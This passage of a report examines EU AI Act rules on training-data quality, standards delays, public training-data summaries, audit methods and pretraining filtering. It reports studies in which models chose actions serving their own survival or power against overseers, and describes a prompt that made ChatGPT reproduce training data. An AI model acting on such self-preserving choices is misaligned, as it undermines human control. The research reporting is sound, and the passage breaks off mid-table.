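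Even if CEN and CENELEC adopt the series, it will give no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites it. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, as a way to meet the Act's requirements on quality management, because the standard's concept of risk and overall aim were too different from the Act's.

### Processes and thresholds

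A standard for data quality can require a procedure, a limit that the provider sets for itself, or a fixed limit. The table shows what each might look like for Maltese text.

| Type of requirement | Possible rule | What compliance shows about the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Measure the amount of Maltese and record it | Only that somebody measured it |
| Provider's own limit | Set a minimum, justify it and reach it | It meets the provider's target |
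| Fixed limit | Include at least 1 billion tokens of Maltese | It contains at least that much |

MrBERT's corpus has 1.63 billion tokens of Maltese and could meet all three rules. JoyAI's web documents contain no Maltese, but the developers could still meet the first rule by recording the amount as zero. They might also meet the second by explaining that they built the model for English and Chinese. Only the third rule, the fixed limit, would distinguish between the two corpora.

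A process standard is easier to satisfy than a fixed limit, because a company can always carry out a procedure but may be unable to reach the limit if too little text exists. For the same reason, a certificate of compliance with a process standard provides less information about the data.

Judging by the published descriptions, prEN 18284 will mainly set procedures and measurement methods. Davenport's outline has no part on minimum values, although other parts could include them. He links the part on governance to Article 10(2) but links no part to Article 10(3).

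There are good reasons to avoid fixed limits. The same standard has to work for exam scoring and surgical robots, and a minimum number of Maltese tokens, for example, would be irrelevant to a system trained on X-ray images. The Chinese thresholds work across many uses only because they mostly test for prohibited content. Requiring a procedure instead of a fixed limit also creates records that an authority can examine, so a provider that set itself an unreasonably low limit would have to defend it.

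But the presumption of conformity weakens this defence. If the Commission cites a process standard as covering Article 10(3), authorities must presume that any provider that followed it has sufficiently representative data, even though the provider chose the limit. The Commission could refuse to cite such a standard, since its checklist calls for objectively verifiable tests. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts against the same criteria and identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems.

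The first standard to be finished, EN 18286, covers quality management. It supports Article 17, which requires providers, among other things, to have procedures for managing data. By following the standard, the bank can already gain a presumption that its procedures are suitable, but not that its data are of good quality.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. In June 2025, it updated the request and extended the deadline to August, according to the European Parliament's research service. The standards bodies missed both dates. At the end of June, about two months before the second deadline, Davenport was still looking for more experts, especially on the governance and life cycle of data sets.

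In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took the emergency step of asking JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

By 21 October 2026, only EN 18286 had been published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The drafts on data sets and bias were still under development, but neither the Luxembourg overview nor the Parliament's note gives their exact stage.

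The history of EN 18286 suggests how long data quality standards may take. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the project was approved in October 2024 and the public enquiry began in October 2025. The Commission cited the standard about a year after the enquiry began. At that pace, a draft data quality standard would have to enter its enquiry by early December 2026 to be cited when the data quality duty takes effect a year later. Even then, providers would have no time to apply the standard before the deadline, which legislators have already postponed partly because standards were late.

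As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead points developers to the Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. A future standard for these models would probably not address data quality, because it would support Articles 53 and 55, which do not require good training data.

### Secrecy and industry influence

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the EU makes AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

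The group relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that the 2024 judgment therefore does not cover drafts. It added that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

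This may be legally correct, but it means that the right of access begins only after the committee has made its choices. The public enquiry comes earlier and is open to everyone, but it does not show who argued for or against a requirement. If somebody proposed a minimum level of representativeness for prEN 18284 and others had it removed, outsiders would probably never know.

On industry's influence, the Commission argued that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. This is weak evidence, because independent experts may include consultants with industry clients, and a count of members cannot show who has most influence on the text. The Commission acknowledged that it had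 no official statistics on whom the experts represent.

In their own reply, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents should stay within the participating organisations, and pointed to the public enquiry as a safeguard. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter's December 2025 issue, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), refers readers who want details to their national standards bodies because all ongoing projects are confidential.

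Consumer groups have similar complaints about European standards in general. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) called for free access to the text of harmonised standards and for public funding to help civil society take part. The EU already funds some participants, including the consumer organisation ANEC, which receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

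In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission keeps the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made non-binding suggestions for how to do so. She publicised this call two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

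### What practitioners do in the meantime

Two studies from the University of Amsterdam show how people who work with data in the EU manage without standards. In the larger one, Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 practitioners in 24 countries, mainly in November 2024. They sent the questionnaire to contacts in more than 50 organisations and asked them to pass it on. To encourage honest answers, they asked about everyday work and did not mention legal obligations.

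The most common practice was filling in missing values, which 66 percent of respondents selected. Fifty-four percent aligned the data's attributes with the project's goals, and 50 percent checked data for accuracy. The most common problems were missing critical values (43 percent), poor documentation (41 percent) and privacy (37 percent), while 30 percent reported biased data.

These percentages have margins of error of about 7 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the respondents were not a random sample. Nearly 30 percent of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The most popular practice, filling in missing values, is of little relevance to web text, which has no empty cells. Even in a table of job applicants, replacing a missing date with an estimate makes the data more complete but may add an error.

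Respondents who reported problems with bias were also more likely to work on fair representation, with a correlation of 0.58. Teams probably do this work where bias is already a visible problem, so Wang and colleagues sensibly do not conclude that the work is ineffective.

For the other study, Wang, Groth and two co-authors interviewed 14 practitioners for about an hour each between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models in fields such as banking, retail and health, and four were legal or compliance staff at audit firms. The interviewers also asked what the practitioners' teams would actually do in three hypothetical situations: a model that performed worse for some groups, a data set of unclear origin, and preparation for an audit.

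Many participants knew the GDPR well, but their knowledge of the AI Act was much less consistent. They found it hard to trace data through their own companies. One data scientist at a bank said that reconstructing a data set's full history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". The same data scientist spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report. None of the organisations had a unified bias-assessment tool that would meet Article 10 of the AI Act. Some teams documented where their data came from only after something had gone wrong or a regulator had asked.

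Practitioners also described pressure to ignore problems. Several said they would refuse to use a data set of unclear origin, but one practitioner might still experiment with it to see whether it helped. Another wanted to fix a model's poor results for some groups, but the business wanted to keep using the model. Responsibility was sometimes unclear. In one company, the data team and the lawyers each thought the other was reviewing the procedures.

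The interviews show only what people say they do, and 14 volunteers cannot show how common these problems are. Most participants worked on purpose-built systems such as fraud detection and sales forecasting, so the findings apply only indirectly to general-purpose models. But a large bank that struggles to trace data through its own departments is unlikely to find it easier to trace another company's web corpus.

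A process standard could still be quite useful to these practitioners. They asked for clear roles, regular reviews, and templates or checklists for approving data sets and preparing for audits. A standard can provide all of these without setting any thresholds. Better procedures would not add Maltese text to a pretraining corpus, but they might help the bank notice the lack of Maltese before it used the tool to rank applicants.

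## Documentation duties and templates

The European standards on data quality are unfinished, but developers of general-purpose models already have to describe their training data in writing. They prepare the fullest description for the AI Office, which can also request it on behalf of national authorities, according to the European Commission. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter version, and anyone can read a public summary. These documentation duties don't set a minimum standard for the data.

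### What authorities and customers receive

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a developer must record for the authorities about its training, testing and validation data:

- their type and origin, and how the developer curated them, for example by cleaning and filtering;
- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics;
- how the developer obtained and selected them;
- where applicable, its measures to detect unsuitable sources and its methods to detect identifiable biases.

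Under Annex XII, customers such as the bank are entitled only to the type, origin and curation methods.

The Code of Practice combines the two lists in its Model Documentation Form, which shows who receives each entry. Most of the data entries need only a general description. For example, a developer might describe the scope of its data as text from all over the world, on many subjects and mainly in English. A developer that used no methods to detect bias can apparently say so and still complete the form. Developers that sign the Code also promise to ensure the quality of their documentation, but this only requires them to describe their data accurately, even if the data is bad.

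The entry on bias would probably help the bank most, and only authorities receive it.

### The public summary template

Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training.

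In the opening part, the developer ticks one of three size ranges for each type of data. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so one corpus in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of another. The developer also describes the languages in its data, especially official EU languages, but does not have to give figures. It must mention regional or demographic characteristics only if the information is relevant and readily available.

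The main part covers sources, in different levels of detail.

| Source | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Public data sets | Names of large ones, general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and of what type |
| Other private data sets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Its own crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of content, top domain names |
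| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market |

A public data set counts as large if it exceeds 3 percent of the developer's public data of that type. For a developer with 6 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 180 billion tokens, about 110 times the amount of Maltese in MrBERT's corpus. A collection of Maltese text will therefore hardly ever appear by name unless the developer volunteers it.

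The developer must list the top 10 percent of domain names from its own crawl, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. If each crawled 2 million domains, a large developer would have to list 200,000 and a start-up 1,000. The scope of this rule caused some confusion, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The bank could search such a list for addresses ending in .mt or for the websites of Maltese colleges. But sites with little text rank low, so many small Maltese sites could be in the corpus without being on the list.

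The last part covers how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. It expressly excludes data selection, such as filtering to make the model more capable, which is the purpose of most quality filters. A developer therefore does not have to tell the public how it removed garbled pages, or how much Maltese text it discarded in the process.

The Commission nevertheless expects the summary to help companies like the bank assess the diversity of the data, so that they can take measures against discrimination. The bank would have to make that assessment from a description of the languages, which may be one sentence long.

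The European Commission requires developers to update the summary every six months if further training changes its content, or sooner if the change is significant. Summaries of models released before August 2025 may have gaps if the developer explains why it cannot retrieve the missing information.

### Datasheets and data cards

Researchers had designed similar forms years before the AI Act. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The people who create a data set answer questions about why and how they made it, what it contains and how others should use it. Some of the questions closely resemble the requirements of Article 10(3). If the data are a sample of a larger set, the creators explain whether the sample is representative and how they checked. They also describe missing information,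 errors and noise. In 2022, Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google proposed data cards, structured summaries that also explain important choices and suit readers with different levels of expertise.

The EU's public template keeps the questions about origin but has no field for errors, missing information or representativeness. The omission makes sense because the template is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, but it limits what a summary can contribute to data quality.

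A datasheet can reveal serious flaws if its writers have access to the data. In 2021, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote one for BookCorpus, a collection of 11,038 books that Google had used to train an early language model. They found that it contained only 7,185 different books and that romances were heavily overrepresented. As outsiders, they could do this because they were able to obtain a copy, which is impossible for most corpora today.

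### What developers have published

Large developers were slow to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised both companies for publishing only brief descriptions of their data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Many more appeared shortly before enforcement began on 2 August. For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, though the model came out the previous December.

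OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills in nearly every field of the template, but often with little information. It names one public data set, Common Crawl, but not the versions OpenAI used. Where the template requires domain names, it lists kinds of website, such as "region-specific portals". The question about licensed data has boxes for yes and no, but OpenAI added a third, "Other", and ticked that. The summary also says the data has "substantial representation across EU official languages", which is vague enough that it could also describe MrBERT's corpus, where Maltese makes up 0.027 percent.

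Other entries are more informative. OpenAI names its crawler and three of its own models that generated synthetic data. It confirms that it uses interactions with products such as ChatGPT when users' settings allow it. It also reports crawled data going back to March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but does not explain who collected the earliest pages.

Other large developers have left similar gaps. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by the first week of enforcement. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Mistral had not named its crawler, which makes it harder for website owners to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it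 did. xAI did not mention removing images of child sexual abuse. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers all versions of Gemini 3 Pro in one document. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions quality filtering to improve the data's reliability, but only in general terms.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) defines a summary as transparent if it is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and as useful if it lets people understand the training and act on what they learn. The table shows some of the grades listed in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* in early December 2026.

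| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Of the 64 graded summaries, 11 earned at least a B+ for usefulness and 27 earned a D+ or worse. Apertus does well because its developers published the data and code anyway. The grades depend partly on judgement, and they do not measure the quality of the training data, so a developer could earn an A by clearly describing very poor data.

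The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, uses criteria that go beyond the law, such as whether a company discloses the mix of languages and subjects in its data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, although the researchers had also changed the criteria. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that training data remained one of the most opaque areas. The index came out before most of the EU summaries, but these would probably not have raised the scores much, since they seldom give figures for languages or subjects.

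### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, which the bank could use if a developer withheld documentation.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright compliance. The Commission contacted developers that had not published a summary or had ignored its informal questions. A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine over a summary seems to be public so far. The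 requests that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described in November concerned safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AI Accountability Lab could find 39 summaries in August and 80 in December. Some of these cover new models, and the lab may have become better at finding summaries, but the threat of fines presumably contributed to the increase. The lab still lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't.

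The AI Office can easily see whether a developer has left out its domain names. It is much less likely to discover a false statement about the data, because it will only check whether developers have filled in the template correctly, not whether they used particular works.

### Trade secrets and coarse summaries

Developers used to disclose more about their training data. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's. By 2024, according to Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024), training data had become one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

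Developers argue that a detailed summary would let competitors copy their work. This is most convincing for how they select documents and the proportions in which they mix sources, because they work these out through expensive experiments. The Commission largely accepted the argument and did not require the exact mix. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the result as watered down, because the group had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of data sets. Fortune (2025) reported a similar complaint from copyright holders, who said a draft of the Code of Practice set the bar too low to give them meaningful help.

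The trade secret argument is weaker for domain names, since any website owner can check the site's records for the crawler's visits. Developers could reply that a complete list would still reveal their priorities. A more important reason for their silence is probably that such a list would help people sue them, and Orr also thinks that copyright lawsuits have encouraged secrecy. But the summary is supposed to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so the risk of lawsuits is a poor reason to withhold it. The Commission has already weighed trade secrets against transparency and decided that developers must list the names.

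Compiling the list should take little work for a company that has kept its crawl, because a simple program can add up the text from each domain. It may take more work for old data with poor records. Critics can also point to open projects that publish everything, although these do not depend on secret data to make money. A few commercial developers also do fairly well. Bria AI's summaries for its image models earned a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, but Bria trains on licensed images, so disclosure is less risky for it.

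Much of this dispute concerns copyright, such as whether a developer used a novelist's book. Settling it would not necessarily help the bank, which needs to know how much Maltese text the training data contains and what that text is about. Competitors would learn little from figures for each language, and MrBERT's developers published theirs, so protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to leave them out.

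### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) traces how the wording became vaguer. The bill originally required "a description" of the data. After industry objected, legislators reduced this to a high-level summary, allowed general ranges for the number of data points and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft. The bill's supporters included the California Labor Federation, which was worried about AI systems that assess workers and job applicants.

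The law's twelve items include how the data sets further the system's intended purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data. The first of these is closer to Article 10's idea of relevance than anything in the EU's public template.

| | EU: authorities | EU: customers | EU: public | California: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Number of data points | Not required | One of three bands | General range |
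| Sources | Type and origin | Type and origin | Large public data sets, top domains | Sources or owners |
| Quality filtering | Methods | Methods | Not required | Whether and why |
| Detecting bias | Methods, where applicable | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Minimum quality | None | None | None | None |

Early compliance was mixed. OpenAI posted a short, general description. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI products, saying that the data "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detailed description of the three and tried to cover every item. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

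xAI sued instead. It argued that the law forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, and to speak against its will, in violation of the First. It added that the law does not explain how the information would help consumers, so the real beneficiaries would be competitors. A federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026, and it is appealing, as Orr reports. Meanwhile, xAI has published summaries in the EU, where the template is in some ways more demanding and the possible fines are far larger. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and under the state's unfair competition law the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

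### From description to access

Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of disclosure and ask which one each policy goal requires.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Facts about the data set | Learn what steps the developer took to improve quality |
| 1b | Facts about the supply chain | Learn about licences, consent and data workers |
| 2a | Answers about whether a given text is included | Find their own book or personal details |
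| 2b | Part of the data, such as a sample | Assess representativeness, if the sample is random and large enough |
| 2c | All the data | Assess representativeness fully |

Neither AB 2013 nor the EU's documentation rules go beyond the first two levels. The paper calls the distance between a law's goals and the disclosures needed to reach them the specification gap. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs level 2a disclosure, but receives a statement that the data may include copyrighted works.

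Even a well-specified duty can fail if nobody checks the answers, which Shen and colleagues call the enforcement gap. They compare summaries of AI training data with nutrition labels, which inspired some of these summaries. In 1994, US officials tested random samples of food and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Checking training data takes more specialised skills than most agencies have. Honest disclosure can also expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims that cost more than a fine for saying too little.

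The third problem, the impact gap, is that accurate disclosures may change nothing. Most people will not read them, and those who do may find that every good model uses similar data. Companies can also comply unhelpfully by declaring too much, which carries little risk. For example, after US law required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material carries a similarly small risk.

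The comparison with food fits consumers better than it fits the bank, which has compliance staff to read a summary and can choose between several suppliers. The impact gap could therefore be much smaller for business customers if the documents contained figures they could use. Shen and colleagues recommend writing for intermediaries such as journalists and researchers, giving each disclosure one clear goal, and using a standard format. The EU has a standard format but no central register of summaries, according to the website *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*.

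### Why representativeness requires a random sample

Even a detailed description cannot show that data are representative, because it may be wrong, as the language labels on the "Bosnian" documents in HPLT 3.0 were. A few examples chosen by the developer would not show this either, because the developer could choose good ones.

The sample also has to be large if a group is small. With the margin of error set to a fraction r of the share p itself, the formula used earlier for error rates gives a sample of about

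n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

documents. Suppose 0.027 percent of documents are in Maltese, the same as its share of MrBERT's tokens. A sample of 4,000, as in the Chinese tests, would contain about one. To estimate the share to within a tenth of its value, the auditor would need about 1.4 million documents. Software can identify the language of that many quickly, and people could then read the 380 or so in Maltese to see what they are about. For features that software recognises badly, such as whether a text describes working with a disability, the task would be far more expensive.

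An auditor could save effort by requesting a random sample of only the documents the developer labelled as Maltese. About 380 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong labels to within five percentage points. But the sample would miss Maltese documents that the developer labelled as another language.

No current rule entitles the bank or the public to such a sample. Authorities cannot get one from the bank under Article 74 either, because the bank does not have the corpus. The AI Office can demand further information from the model's developer, but only to check compliance with the Act, and the Act does not require the developer's training data to be representative.

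A search function that let customers check whether a given text is in the corpus would be a partial substitute. The bank could use it to look up official descriptions of each Maltese certificate. This would show which subjects are missing, but not whether the proportions are right. Developers could offer the search function without handing over any documents.

### What technical checks can establish

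Someone who has only the finished model can sometimes show that a particular text was in its training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce thousands of training passages by telling it to repeat a single word forever. But a model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the text was absent, because models memorise only part of their training data. Reproduction does not always prove that a text was present. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models completed passages word for word although their training data contained none of the passages' word sequences, apparently by combining fragments of other texts.

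A subtler method, membership inference, tests whether the model finds a text more predictable than similar texts it cannot have seen. For a single document, this often works little better than guessing, but weak signals add up. Suppose training makes texts more predictable by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. With n texts in each group, the difference reaches two standard errors when

0.1 / √(2/n) = 2

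which gives n = 800. A newspaper could therefore detect that a developer had used its archive, while somebody with one blog post could not. The newspaper would also need 800 comparable articles that the developer had certainly not used. It could take articles published after the training, but those cover different events, which can produce the same signal.

The mix of languages in the training data is harder for outsiders to establish than the presence of an archive, but the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, provides one indirect clue. It builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent combinations of characters in a sample of text, so the order of the merges depends on the languages in that sample. In 2024, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used the merge order to estimate that 39 percent of the data behind GPT-4o's tokeniser was in languages other than English.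 This is weak evidence about the model's own data, because developers can train the tokeniser on a different mix.

Some facts leave no trace in a model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the developer paid its data workers. Authorities depend on records and complaints for these facts.

Cryptography could make it harder to deceive an auditor who gets access to the training data. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its corpus before training and later prove that it had trained on exactly those data. The auditor could then draw a random sample and know that the developer had not prepared a cleaner corpus for the inspection. Shen and colleagues list this as a direction for research because the methods would first have to become much more efficient. Even then, someone who knows Maltese would have to read the sample to check whether the documents labelled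 as Maltese are in Maltese, and whether any explain what a vocational certificate is worth.

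## Whether rules on training data change how models behave

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's corpus contains almost no real Maltese, and the developer adds some. Job applicants in Malta benefit only if the new text changes how the bank's tool ranks them. The argument that a data quality duty improves behaviour has four premises:

1. The duty leads developers to change their data.
2. Changing the data changes the model.
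3. The change survives post-training.
4. Authorities can detect a breach.

The argument needs all four. If developers ignore the duty, or the model barely responds to the new data, or post-training undoes the effect, applicants are no better off. And if nobody can detect a breach, developers have less reason to comply. (Some reasons for regulating training data, such as privacy and copyright, do not depend on this argument.)

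### Whether a duty changes the data

The data quality duty applies to no one before December 2027, so nobody can observe its effect yet. The closest evidence comes from copyright, where the Apertus team deleted about 8 percent of its English tokens to respect opt-outs. Developers can therefore act on a rule when it is clear which documents it covers. The requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" does not identify any particular documents, and a developer may find it cheaper to exclude high-risk uses than to improve its corpus.

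Developers also change their training data for their own reasons. Anthropic has experimented with removing text about weapons of mass destruction, citing its own safety policy. According to the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, the company now also trains on many documents in which an AI assistant does the right thing in morally difficult situations. No data quality duty required either change. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but none has said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. If training data improves after 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the law.

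### What a model loses when developers remove text

The evidence that changing the data changes the model is much better. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 percent of the main corpus and 9 percent of a smaller set used at the end of pretraining. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the stricter filter would have dropped from the smaller set.

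The researchers then tested the models on published biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the harder of two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred steps.

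However, the filtered models could still answer such questions if they received a passage containing the answer. The tests of harmless biology left out virology because it overlapped too much with the material that the filter was supposed to remove. A model trained this way may rank job applicants just as well as an unfiltered one, but could give a hospital worse advice on infectious diseases.

Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models of an unspecified "medium" size, with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the models' advantage over guessing:

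(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The unfiltered model evidently contained little information about the subject, so there was not much to remove. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, prose or code. The results for mathematics were noisier.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's accuracy on test documents can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. Their best classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.96 but needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus. They therefore scanned the corpus with a lighter classifier, which scored 0.94, and tried adding the better one as a second step. With the second step, the trained model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to test the classifiers. An authority therefore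 cannot tell from a provider's excellent accuracy score whether the filter improved the model.

### How text about AI affects a model's choices

A model can also learn habits from its corpus. For example, it might learn how an AI is expected to behave from the many stories and articles on the web about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. They left the web text unchanged for one model and removed most discussion of AI for another. For the third, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, and for the fourth, synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training data.

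Each model then chose between two actions in each of thousands of invented scenarios. One action was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own survival or power against the wishes of the people in charge. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
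| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary web text may have had no strong tendency either way. But chance cannot explain the fall to 9 percent, or to 6 percent in scenarios the added documents did not cover.

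The model trained with good examples throughout pretraining behaved better but scored lower on tests of ability. After post-training, it averaged 45 percent on seven tests, compared with 49 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. On an easy science test, it scored 74 percent, compared with 85 percent. Adding the good examples only towards the end of pretraining reduced the average by just 2 points. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than carrying out a long task, where a model has many more opportunities to misbehave.

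Article 10 would not have required any of these changes. A novel about a treacherous computer doesn't count as an error, because it is fiction. Removing all such novels makes a corpus less complete, and adding 5 billion tokens of invented stories makes it less representative by almost any measure. Under Article 10's quality criteria, the change that most improved the models' choices might even count as a flaw.

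### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples, but the effect of the pretraining data clearly persisted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples.

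But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI started with a higher rate than the one trained on ordinary web text and finished with a lower one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. They also note that their safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic language rather than deception, and that leading developers use more extensive methods. Better post-training might have removed more of the difference between the models.

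Researchers disagree about how much post-training can fix problems learned in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) argues that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them, which is a reason to filter the data before pretraining. In the discrimination experiments discussed earlier, fine-tuning corrected some biases and left others hidden.

The most direct evidence against filtering comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant while raising the share of 4chan from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and used an automatic tool to rate the models' output. The table gives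 toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for prompts about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
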